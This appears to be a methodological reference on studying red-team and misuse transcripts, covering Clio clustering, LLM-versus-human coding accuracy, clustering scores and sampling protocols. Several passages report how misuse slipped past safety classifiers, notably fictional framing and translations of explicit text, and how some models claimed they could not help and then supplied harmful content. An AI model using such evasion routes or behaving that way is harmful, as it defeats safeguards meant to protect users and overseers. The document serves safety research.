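Clio helped find coordinated misuse. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Someone coding one transcript at a time would probably miss both patterns, as they would the template insults of 2022.

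Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The most interesting clusters were those where the two disagreed:

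- The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.
- They flagged 31 per cent of a cluster about unconstrained fictional role-play with sensitive themes, and 60 per cent of one about an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence.
- They wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, some programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

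Fictional framing may therefore have hidden material from the classifiers as well as from chatbots. However, the researchers judged misses against Claude's own ratings, which they treated as the truth because they correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on the 200 reviewed conversations. The 31 per cent figure does not mean the classifiers missed violations in the other 69 per cent, since some of that role-play may have been harmless.

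Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's clusters as leads that need further checking, and authorised staff read conversations from suspicious clusters before taking action. They also acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The first model processes every conversation it receives, but the system reports only groups, so a unique attack can go unreported.

### Clusters without the conversations

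Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* explains that researchers outside AI companies have had to choose between the companies' own analyses and public datasets that skew towards casual use. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies using Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups were a language technology lab at Stanford, an Oxford lab that studies human information processing, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The groups received the names, descriptions and sizes of the clusters, along with tallies for multiple-choice questions, but never the conversations themselves.

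Anthropic staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the shares that they redacted or removed:

| Group | Clusters | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question. Anthropic removed that question's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

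Anthropic redacted only small shares of the clusters, but it chose those that revealed how users had got around its safeguards. It shared most descriptions of misuse, so the outside groups could learn a good deal about the subjects of misuse but much less about the tactics that worked. The percentages are shares of all clusters, most of which presumably describe ordinary use, so Anthropic may have redacted a much larger share of the clusters about misuse.

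The groups could try out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But on the Claude data, they could not check whether a cluster's name fit its members, look for counterexamples, or code a sample themselves.

Such checks matter because, as Anthropic warned the groups, a model that must answer a question about every conversation will do so even without evidence. Asked about a user's attitude to running, it might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sedentary activities. Cluster names also tend to be uncharitable, partly because the naming prompt slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Legal guidance, for example, may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters, and Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a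 behaviour is.

Anthropic also points out that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic, so they don't show how accurately the method clusters users' emotions or Claude's behaviour. A question about tactics would likewise need its own validation. It would also need "no particular tactic" as a possible answer, because the model might otherwise attribute a tactic to every plain request.

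### Tests against human coders

In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) tested whether a model could replace one human coder. They used 263 comments from an experiment in which computer science students looked for vulnerabilities in code and explained their answers. They chose unpublished data so that the models could not have seen the labels in training. Four people had coded the comments, and the test used nine yes-or-no codes, such as whether a comment named a variable, described a possible exploit or expressed uncertainty.

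| Model, with the most detailed prompt | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% | 0.61 |

The human coders had an average kappa of 0.97 with their reviewers. That benchmark is inflated because each reviewer checked labels a colleague had already written instead of coding the comments blind, but a kappa of 0.26 is still poor.

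Longer instructions helped very little. The four models had an average kappa of 0.37 when given only the names of the codes, and 0.42 when also given definitions. Adding other people's labels as examples lowered the average to 0.35, and also explaining pairs of similar comments with opposite labels brought it back to 0.42.

Some mistakes came from reading words too literally. One student wrote that, by elimination, no other lines seemed vulnerable. The human coders took this to mean that the student had found no vulnerability, but DeepSeek also coded it as describing the specific vulnerability. GPT-5 and Claude sometimes treated "it is likely that" as expressing uncertainty, which the human coders did not. Other failures may have had more to do with the set-up. The models had to fill in a whole spreadsheet at once, and with one prompt GPT-5 marked every comment as naming a variable. Newer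 models have since replaced these four, and coding one comment at a time might also have improved the results.

In an earlier University of Maryland study, *Are LLMs Reliable for Qualitative Coding in Security?* (Nawathe, Kadthala and Chowdhury, 2024), two people coded 273 tweets about ChatGPT and security for sentiment, type of discussion and topic. After each batch, they discussed their disagreements and rewrote the codebook's definitions. Two small models then coded the tweets with each version of the codebook. The table gives the range of kappa across the three categories.

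| Coders | First codebook | Final codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.43–0.55 | 0.88–0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini and the agreed human codes | 0.29–0.48 | 0.31–0.51 |
| Llama 8B and the agreed human codes | 0.24–0.35 | 0.26–0.44 |

Nawathe and colleagues emphasise that the models generally improved as the codebook matured, but the people improved far more. One possible reason is that the people, who had attended the discussions, shared an understanding that was missing from the written definitions. The models had only those definitions. Each batch had only 33 to 62 tweets, and the models were modest even for 2024, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between the people and the models.

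Both studies asked models to apply codes that people had already chosen. Models' ability to discover codes is harder to test. In *Position*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 studies that used language models for thematic analysis, 36 of which had the models build themes from the data. About 40 per cent of the studies evaluated their results by people's qualitative judgement, 27 per cent by automatic measures of similarity, 20 per cent by a mixture, and 13 per cent by how useful the results were for some task. Yi and colleagues found no accepted gold standard. Even studies that reported the same measure often used different embeddings to calculate it, so their scores are not comparable.

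They also note that a model's themes only partly overlap with people's. One model theme may correspond to several human ones, and some human themes may have no counterpart. The topics and themes in the Facebook study overlapped in much the same way, so the problem remains when a language model replaces LDA.

### Harmful and adversarial text

The best agreement between models and people on red-team material comes from a narrow question, whether an attack succeeded. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) used a GPT model to judge this for automated attacks in several languages, and two people judged a sample from each location by the same criteria. Fleiss's kappa among the two people and the model was 0.962 for the United States and 0.650 for India. The figure for India was lower because one human reviewer was strict, while the other agreed with the model perfectly. With a success threshold of 3 instead of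 4, kappa for India rose to 0.985. That last figure is weaker evidence because the threshold was changed after the disagreement was seen, but the model clearly applied this criterion about as well as a person.

Agreement can fall quickly when a code requires more interpretation. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide* (2026), a model coded chatbots' replies to users who had mentioned suicidal thoughts and refused a referral. A researcher coded 100 replies without seeing the model's answers. Kappa was 0.54 for the type of person or service a reply recommended, and only 0.28 for whether the reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot. The researchers analysed only codes with a kappa above 0.60, so they dropped these two. Testing each code separately was sensible because an average could have hidden the weak ones.

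Models can also flag too much text as harmful. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, documents systematic over-detection by automated classifiers. Their most confident false positives were concentrated among comments that criticised policy. In a red-team corpus, a classifier making a similar error could code an ordinary political question as an attack.

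People are not a perfect standard for this kind of text either. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), human annotators of election-related posts agreed with one another less than the models did, especially about satire. Two doctoral researchers labelled harmful material for *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), and they sometimes disagreed because one of them did not know an obscure offensive term. A model that has seen more slang might do better on such cases.

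The same study shows how models can mishandle harmless tasks that involve harmful text. Some models presented a rewritten text as more proper when it was still harmful. Others said they could not help and then supplied different harmful content. Coding a red-team transcript is also a harmless task on harmful text, so a model doing it might refuse to describe an attack or describe it too mildly. Clio's instructions tell the model not to hesitate over harmful topics, yet Tamkin and colleagues still suspected evasiveness in their results. A researcher can count outright refusals but can't tell from a description alone whether it has been softened.

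### A codebook that people revise and a model applies

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined automatic coding with human revision to study what harms people attribute to AI in their own words. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and a Gemini model selected about 575,000 that described harm from AI or distress about it. The researchers had refined the model's instructions by labelling several hundred posts themselves and studying its mistakes.

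They checked this filter on 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected, and reported a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. Those figures imply that 35 of the accepted posts and one of the rejected posts belonged in the dataset. But in the full collection, rejected posts outnumbered accepted ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 of all rejected posts belonged, the filter missed up to 100,000 posts and its recall was closer to 0.80. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one post, but a balanced sample can overstate a filter's recall when most posts are rejected.

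The researchers then drafted a codebook with six features, including who suffered the harm, how severe the post's author considered it, and which AI capability was involved. They had the model apply the codebook to 200 posts, looked for errors and rewrote the definitions. After three rounds of this, the model coded all 575,000 posts. Two researchers checked the codes on 94 posts. Precision was between 80 and 100 per cent for five features and 67 per cent for the sixth, who had used the AI tool. People also agreed least about that feature, because many posts were vague.

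The model created the categories of harm. It extracted short phrases, such as "API token leaks", from a summary of each post and merged them in batches until about 43,000 remained. It then arranged the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers allowed two to eight subcategories per category, but the model gave eleven categories exactly four each and the remaining one three. This regularity probably comes more from the model than from the posts. Dropping the less common phrases also removed rare harms before the model made the final list.

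Even so, the list contained some discoveries. Rowe and colleagues compared it with the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert taxonomy. The list fully covered 13 of them, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the centralisation of power. It also had subcategories that the taxonomy lacked, such as grief at losing an AI companion, with about 8,500 posts. The number of these posts rose sharply in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew a model that many people had grown attached to. A fixed list of harms would probably have spread them across broader categories.

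When the model assigned posts to the finished categories, its labels had a precision of 89.2 per cent on a sample of 60 posts. The reviewers judged only the labels the model had chosen, so this figure does not measure how many correct labels the model missed. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell how a team of people would have divided the same posts, and they describe the taxonomy as a scouting tool.

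### Clear instructions and shared errors

Language models have removed most of the labor of applying a well-defined code to a large corpus. They can also apply distinctions that embeddings tend to blur, because the researcher can state those distinctions directly. For example, a model given the right definitions could separate the refusals from the confused apologies in the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, because it could use the text before each one.

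The result depends on how the instructions are worded, sometimes unpredictably. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), asking a model to reason step by step lowered its kappa from 0.43 to 0.36 when the prompt lacked detailed coding instructions. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) held a workshop with 25 software engineering researchers, who expected gains in speed and scale but worried about reproducibility and lost context. Those were opinions, but the prompt tests support the worry about reproducibility.

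A single model can also repeat the same mistake across an entire corpus. Two human coders often make different mistakes, which then show up as disagreements. Using several models can help if their errors differ. Suppose three models each label 80 per cent of transcripts correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority label is correct for about 90 per cent of transcripts (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all make the same mistakes, the majority label is correct for only 80 per cent, and the models' perfect agreement makes the labels look more accurate than they are.

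Real models probably fall somewhere in between. *Me and My Bot* (2026) had three models code 5,504 Reddit posts about AI companions. Each model's kappa with the majority label was between 0.44 and 0.62, so the models did not always make the same choices. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which examines how 60 language models behave when a user pushes them, used six models from three companies as coders. A code counted only if at least three of them applied it, and each model had to support it with an exact quotation from the transcript.

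The quotations make it easy for a person to catch an invented code. They help less with gradual escalation, which no single sentence shows. If none of the models detects the pattern, there is no quotation to check, and a person will find it only by reading transcripts that the models left uncoded.

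## Measuring agreement and designing a study that uses both methods

Many of the comparisons so far depend on someone's judgement that a cluster and a code look alike. Measuring this match is harder than measuring agreement between two human coders, because a cluster has no name until a person gives it one, and a study may have 38 clusters but only 20 codes. Several scores avoid both problems, but their results depend heavily on which codes the researcher chooses to compare.

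### Scoring clusters against codes

Suppose an algorithm has divided 100 transcripts into two clusters of 50. A reader who hasn't seen the clusters has coded each transcript for its subject (a deception or an insult) and its tactic (a story or a plain request).

| | Deception | Insult | Story | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Cluster 2 | 5 | 45 | 25 | 25 |

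Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains mostly one code, and completeness is high when each code falls mostly into one cluster. Both use entropy, which measures how uncertain a label is. For labels with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

homogeneity = 1 − (average entropy of the codes within a cluster) / (entropy of the codes overall)

completeness = 1 − (average entropy of the clusters within a code) / (entropy of the clusters overall)

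The averages give larger groups more weight. The subjects split 50 to 50 overall, which gives an entropy of 1, and 90 to 10 within each cluster, which gives an entropy of 0.47. Homogeneity is therefore 0.53, and completeness is the same because the table is symmetrical. The tactics split evenly overall and within each cluster, so their homogeneity and completeness are both 0.

Homogeneity and completeness diverge when the number of clusters changes. If the researcher cut each cluster in half at random, homogeneity would stay at about 0.53 but completeness would fall to about 0.27. Neither score corrects for chance, and 100 clusters of one transcript each would have a perfect homogeneity of 1.

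The adjusted Rand index does correct for chance. It looks at pairs of transcripts and counts how often the clusters and the codes both put a pair together. In the form that *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) uses to compare clusters of embeddings with known labels, it is:

index = (pairs together in both − expected pairs) / (½ × (pairs together in clusters + pairs together in codes) − expected pairs)

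The number of pairs that both methods would put together by chance is the number together in clusters times the number together in codes, divided by the total number of pairs. One hundred transcripts form 4,950 pairs. The clusters, the subject codes and the tactic codes each put 2,450 of them together, so chance would produce about 1,213 matching pairs between the clusters and either set of codes.

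| Compared with | Pairs together in both | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Subject codes | 2,000 | (2,000 − 1,213) / (2,450 − 1,213) = 0.64 |
| Tactic codes | 1,200 | (1,200 − 1,213) / (2,450 − 1,213) = −0.01 |

The same clustering matches one set of codes well and the other no better than chance. A study that codes both subject and tactic should therefore report a separate agreement score for each.

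In this example, 90 per cent of the transcripts are in the right place but the adjusted Rand index is 0.64, so the index can't be read as the percentage placed correctly. Kappa would be 0.80 if each cluster took the name of its main subject. Damianakis and Psounis warn against universal thresholds for a good score. The cut-offs often quoted for the adjusted Rand index (0.90 for excellent, 0.80 for good and 0.65 for moderate) come from a single simulation study.

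The choice of score matters a lot. The researchers' own best clustering of attack templates had an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, an adjusted mutual information of 0.51, and a normalised mutual information, which doesn't correct for chance, of 0.61. Many templates used several techniques, and the researchers treated every combination as a separate category, which produced 631 categories with about seven templates each. Two templates that shared all but one technique counted as different, which made the adjusted Rand index very strict.

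Anthropic's transcripts would raise the same difficulty, since each can have up to six tags. Scoring each code separately, as present or absent, avoids this difficulty and shows which codes the clusters recover.

### What a score can test

The adjusted Rand index doesn't need the category names in two groupings to match, but it still counts every difference between the groupings as disagreement. Baumer and colleagues' objection to scoring themes and topics that describe different things therefore still applies.

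The objection is weaker when the researcher states the coding in advance. The researcher can then use the score to check whether the clusters separate attacks that use a story from attacks that don't. In the example, they do not. The score cannot show whether sorting attacks by story is more illuminating than sorting them by subject, or whether a theory built on either is any good.

A low score may therefore mean only that the two groupings describe different things. In *One note in three*, for example, the clusters of medical-note errors matched the study's existing categories poorly. The researchers concluded that the clusters grouped similar clinical situations rather than rediscovering those categories. That interpretation is reasonable, but it needs to be supported by reading the clusters' contents, because a bad clustering would also have matched poorly.

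Agreement between people is a useful baseline for judging how well a clustering agrees with a person. In *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025), two people independently sorted the same 30 texts into groups. Their groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.91 on Wikipedia texts about cities but −0.001 on scientific papers, although both people were experienced in language technology. It is unreasonable to expect a clustering to match one person's grouping of those papers when a second person's grouping doesn't.

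The same experiment shows that scores not corrected for chance can be misleadingly high. The two people's groupings of the papers averaged 49 out of 100 against the official labels on V-measure, which combines homogeneity and completeness. But the two people agreed with each other only at chance level, and with so few texts, chance may have produced much of their score. A red-team study could have two people sort 100 transcripts freely and report their index beside the algorithm's.

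### What a silhouette score measures

Researchers without any codes often report a silhouette score instead. For each text, it compares the average distance to other texts in the same cluster (a) with the average distance to texts in the nearest other cluster (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

The score for a clustering is the average over all texts. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the clusters are compact and far apart.

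The average silhouette doesn't measure whether a grouping suits the research question, as the four toy requests from the start of this reference show. Grouping them by subject, with the two deceptions together and the two insults together, gives an average silhouette of 0.80. Grouping them by tactic, with the two requests that use a story together and the two direct requests together, gives −0.38. Someone studying tactics would want the second grouping, but it scores lower because these embeddings mainly separate subjects.

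Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, applied the silhouette score to prompts from five safety benchmarks. They tried two embedding models, two ways of reducing the embeddings' dimensions and two distance measures. The combination they chose had one of the highest silhouette scores, 0.470, and was the quickest to run. With those settings, the score peaked at six clusters, while the elbow method gave five. They concluded that the prompts naturally fall into six categories of harm.

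The silhouette score does not support that conclusion. The researchers chose their settings to make it high, so a fairly high score was likely whatever the prompts contained. They also appear to have calculated it after UMAP reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The elbow method adds little independent confirmation because it uses the same distances.

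Prompt length may explain some of the separation. The median prompt has more than 700 characters in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, but between 55 and 136 in the other three benchmarks. GretelAI concentrates on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm, so a cluster about privacy could partly be a cluster of long prompts from one source. Bennion and colleagues recognise length as a confound. They could have tested its effect by clustering prompts of similar length, or by checking whether privacy prompts from the other benchmarks join the same cluster.

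GPT-4 named each cluster by choosing from an existing list of harms after being given four prompts from it, so the cluster names do not show that the categories are natural. GPT-4 could have answered "Other" but never did.

Excluding outliers can also raise a silhouette score, because texts that fit no cluster are the most likely to lower it. *LLMTaxo* (2025), which groups factual claims from social media, reports scores of 0.940, 0.488 and 0.554 on three datasets. These scores exclude the posts that HDBSCAN left outside every cluster, which made up 11, 48 and 41 per cent of the datasets respectively.

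Damianakis and Psounis had technique labels to check the silhouette against. With their best embeddings, HDBSCAN had a silhouette of 0.33 and k-means only 0.12, but the k-means clusters agreed far better with the labels (adjusted mutual information of 0.51, against 0.09 for HDBSCAN). Among algorithms that placed every template in one of 33 clusters, a higher silhouette tended to go with better agreement. The silhouette is therefore a reasonable way to choose between similar clusterings of the same texts, but it can't show that any of them is meaningful.

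### Stability across seeds and settings

Most clustering and topic-modelling programs start from random numbers set by a seed. Fixing the seed lets another researcher reproduce the result exactly, but it doesn't show whether a different seed would produce different groups.

Some methods produce much more consistent groups from run to run than others. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) sorted 12,747 posts about the personal harm done by QAnon into 50 topics, three times with each method. The adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.87 for BERTopic, 0.53 for a method based on a language model and 0.14 for LDA. *TriTopic* (2026) reports only about 0.72 for standard clustering pipelines, so BERTopic's 0.87 may not hold for every corpus.

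Overall scores can hide these changes. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) repeated its LDA analysis of Reddit discussions with five extra seeds. The ranking of topic counts by coherence stayed the same, but matched topics from different runs had an average word overlap of only about 0.34, roughly the overlap between two ten-word lists that share five words. The researchers warn that their 17 themes describe the result from one seed.

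Clustering results depend on settings as well as random seeds. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) reports that BERTopic's topics changed less than those of a structural topic model when researchers changed how they cleaned short survey answers. For attack transcripts, the important settings to vary are probably the embedding model, the minimum cluster size and whether the text includes the chatbot's replies.

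Stable groups can still be wrong. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, generated 50 artificial corpora from ten known topics and ran LDA 50 times on each. The topics from different runs generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics. The test favoured LDA, because the artificial texts were built according to its assumptions. In a real corpus, a worker's template or a chatbot's standard refusal could produce a very stable cluster that isn't a kind of attack.

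A researcher can use the stability of clusters across runs to decide how much detail to report. If the transcripts about drugs stay together in every run but split differently each time into buying, selling and making, the results support a category for drugs but not the three subcategories.

### A hazard in 40 transcripts

Suppose that in 40 of Anthropic's 38,961 transcripts, or about one in a thousand, someone asks for help faking a safety inspection, a harm that nobody has put on a list.

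A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain one of them on average and would miss all 40 about 35 per cent of the time:

(1 − 1,000 / 38,961)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.35

A reader may need more than one example to recognise a new category, and the sample would contain three or more only about 8 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one requires a sample of about 2,800 transcripts, which would take nearly six weeks to read at five minutes each.

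Clustering uses all 40, but they can't form their own cluster when the minimum cluster size is 150, the setting Harandizadeh and colleagues chose. They will end up as outliers or inside a larger group, perhaps one about fraud or workplaces.

Lowering the minimum cluster size allows HDBSCAN to form small clusters. *MorphoCluster* (2020), a system for sorting plankton images, lowers it in stages. HDBSCAN first finds the largest groups, people check them and set them aside, and the next round looks for smaller groups in what remains. This avoids the hundreds of fragments that starting with a very low minimum would produce. The method should also work for red-team transcripts, but only if the 40 requests are close together in the embedding space. Forty attacks that share an unusual tactic but each have a different subject would probably stay scattered.

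The search becomes much easier once a reader has found one case and written a definition. If a language model applied the definition to the whole corpus, found 95 per cent of the true cases and wrongly accepted 2 per cent of the others, it would return 38 true cases and about 778 false ones. Fewer than one in twenty of its selections would be correct, and an unchecked count would be about twenty times the true number. But a person could read these 816 transcripts in under two weeks and find nearly all the requests.

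### Three ways to combine the methods

Clustering transcripts before reading them can reveal patterns that no single transcript shows, such as the template insults of 2022 or the coordinated accounts found with Clio. It can also reveal subjects missing from existing lists, as hacking was.

If a coder reads the transcripts cluster by cluster, the clusters may determine what she notices. When she opens a group named "lying to schools and employers", she is already thinking about subjects and may treat a tactic, such as using a story, as a minor detail. Attacks that share a tactic may be spread across ten groups, so she never sees them side by side. Hiding the cluster names and mixing transcripts from different clusters would reduce these problems.

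Another option is to fix the codes first and look for topics within each one. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *HarmProfile* with more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 language models. They drew up 15 categories and 57 subcategories of harm from safety standards, company policies and earlier benchmarks, then had the models write test cases for programs that detect each kind of harm. For 15 of the subcategories, they ran BERTopic on the texts and had GPT-5.5 merge the resulting topics into 131 larger clusters.

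This design can show the different kinds of text grouped under a single code. The financial scams, for instance, divided into investment fraud (432 texts), false offers of benefits or charity (284), fake jobs (102) and several other kinds. A company that tested only for investment fraud would miss most of them.

Clustering within a single code can still sort transcripts by subject. "Jailbreak" is a code for a tactic, but 10 of its 11 clusters are named for the harm the jailbreak was for, such as cyber intrusion or fraud. Only one, on bypassing policies and suppressing refusals, is named for how the jailbreak works. GPT-5.5's choice of names may explain some of this, but the pattern fits the tendency of embeddings to sort by subject. To study tactics, a researcher would do better to fix the subject and cluster the attacks within it.

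Starting with codes also makes it hard to discover a harm outside the list. In *HarmProfile*, each text got its code from the task that produced it, so no text fell outside the scheme. A study of existing transcripts would need an "Other" category and a plan for clustering and reading the transcripts in it.

*HarmProfile* shows that saturation, the point at which new data stop producing new categories, can depend on how the data are collected. Ma and colleagues had one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write more than 5,000 texts on hatred of protected groups. New topics became rare after about 3,000, but when GPT-5.5 suggested 100 further topics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote valid texts on all of them. Likewise, people who hand-code a corpus until no new codes appear may be wrong to assume that they have found every kind of attack.

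The remaining design keeps the hand coding and the clustering separate until both are finished, as in the Facebook survey study. Only in this design is agreement independent evidence, because neither analysis could influence the other. Disagreements are informative for the same reason. If the readers have a code for persistence and no cluster resembles it, the clustering has missed a distinction that the readers made.

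Blind analysis takes the most work. It can also mislead if the same people then match clusters with codes by eye, as in the Facebook study, instead of counting shared transcripts. The readers may have seen only a sample of the transcripts, so a cluster without a matching code could be something they overlooked or something they never read.

### A workable protocol

A study of a large corpus can begin with a small blind stage and then use the clusters to decide what else to read. For Anthropic's release, it might go like this:

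1. Two people code 200 random transcripts before anyone has seen a cluster. They write a codebook with separate codes for subject and tactic.
2. A third person clusters the attackers' messages with several seeds and at least two embedding models, and records which groups persist.
3. The team chooses one clustering and draws a fixed number of transcripts from every cluster, plus a large sample of the outliers.
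4. The two coders label these transcripts without knowing which cluster they came from, and they both label at least 200 of them to measure agreement.
5. The team compares the clusters with the subject codes and the tactic codes, reads the cases where they part, and revises the codebook.
6. The coders apply the final codebook to the whole sample, and the team weights the counts to represent the corpus.
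7. The team tests any important pattern on transcripts that nobody has read.

Harandizadeh and colleagues found 38 topics, so taking 13 transcripts from each, plus 500 outliers, would give 994 transcripts. One person would need about 100 hours to read these and the first 200 once.

The weighting in step 6 is necessary because small clusters are over-represented in such a sample. Each transcript counts for the size of its group divided by the number read from that group. In this invented corpus of 10,000 transcripts, the coders read 100 from each group and looked for fictional framing:

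| Group | Transcripts | Read | With fictional framing | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cluster | 7,000 | 100 | 10 | 700 |
| Small cluster | 500 | 100 | 60 | 300 |
| Outliers | 2,500 | 100 | 30 | 750 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 100 | 1,750 |

A third of the transcripts the coders read used a story, but the weighted estimate for the corpus is 17.5 per cent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The agreement scores in step 5 need the same weights if they are meant to describe the whole corpus.

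A language model can make the estimates more precise by labelling every transcript, provided that the human sample corrects its errors:

corrected share = model's share + weighted average of (human label − model label)

Here a label is 1 if the code applies and 0 if it doesn't. Damianakis and Psounis used this correction on attacks from a competition. It lowered the share with obfuscation from 68.7 to 63.2 per cent and the share with social engineering from 66.6 to 59.3 per cent. Only one person had labelled their sample of 300 records, so the correction matches the shares to that person's judgement, which another reader might dispute.

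Sampling every cluster does not always help with a rare hazard. The chance of missing all 40 requests about safety inspections depends on where the clustering has put them:

| Location of the 40 transcripts | Transcripts read there | Chance of missing all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest topic (152 transcripts) | 13 | 2% |
| The outliers (11,365) | 500 | 16% |
| The largest topic (3,484) | 13 | 86% |

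For the first two locations, the protocol does much better than the 35 per cent for a simple random sample of 1,000, but it does much worse if the largest topic has absorbed them. Taking more transcripts from large topics, or clustering those topics again with a lower minimum size, would reduce this weakness.

### Harms that the instructions leave out

No protocol can find an attack that nobody tried, and what people try depends partly on what the organisers tell them. Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions in an experiment reported in November 2026. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including Anthropic's from 2022, and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions.

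An attacking model then wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them automatically. The researchers tried all of these on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Names only a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
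| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of detail depended on the kind of harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions succeeded most often (22.7 per cent), whereas for physical harm and harm to autonomy they succeeded least often. In the statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31).

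The results for examples and definitions are less certain. There were only five sets of original instructions, and each either included them or didn't, so another difference between the exercises could explain the gap. The attackers were also programs, and human attackers may follow instructions less literally.

The experiment supports the claim that instructions influence what an exercise finds. It doesn't show how many harms a given set of instructions would leave out, because it measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how many kinds of harm they covered. Feffer and colleagues add that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms its instructions didn't cover, which follows from logic as much as from their data.

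Researchers who analyse an existing corpus should therefore publish the attackers' instructions with the clusters and codes. They can also ask people who haven't seen the codebook to list the harms they would expect, then report which of those harms appear in no transcripts. If the corpus is still growing, the organisers can request attacks that try to elicit those harms, much as Ma and colleagues did with their 100 extra topics. For Anthropic's 2022 release, such a list would probably have included malicious code, with a count of zero.
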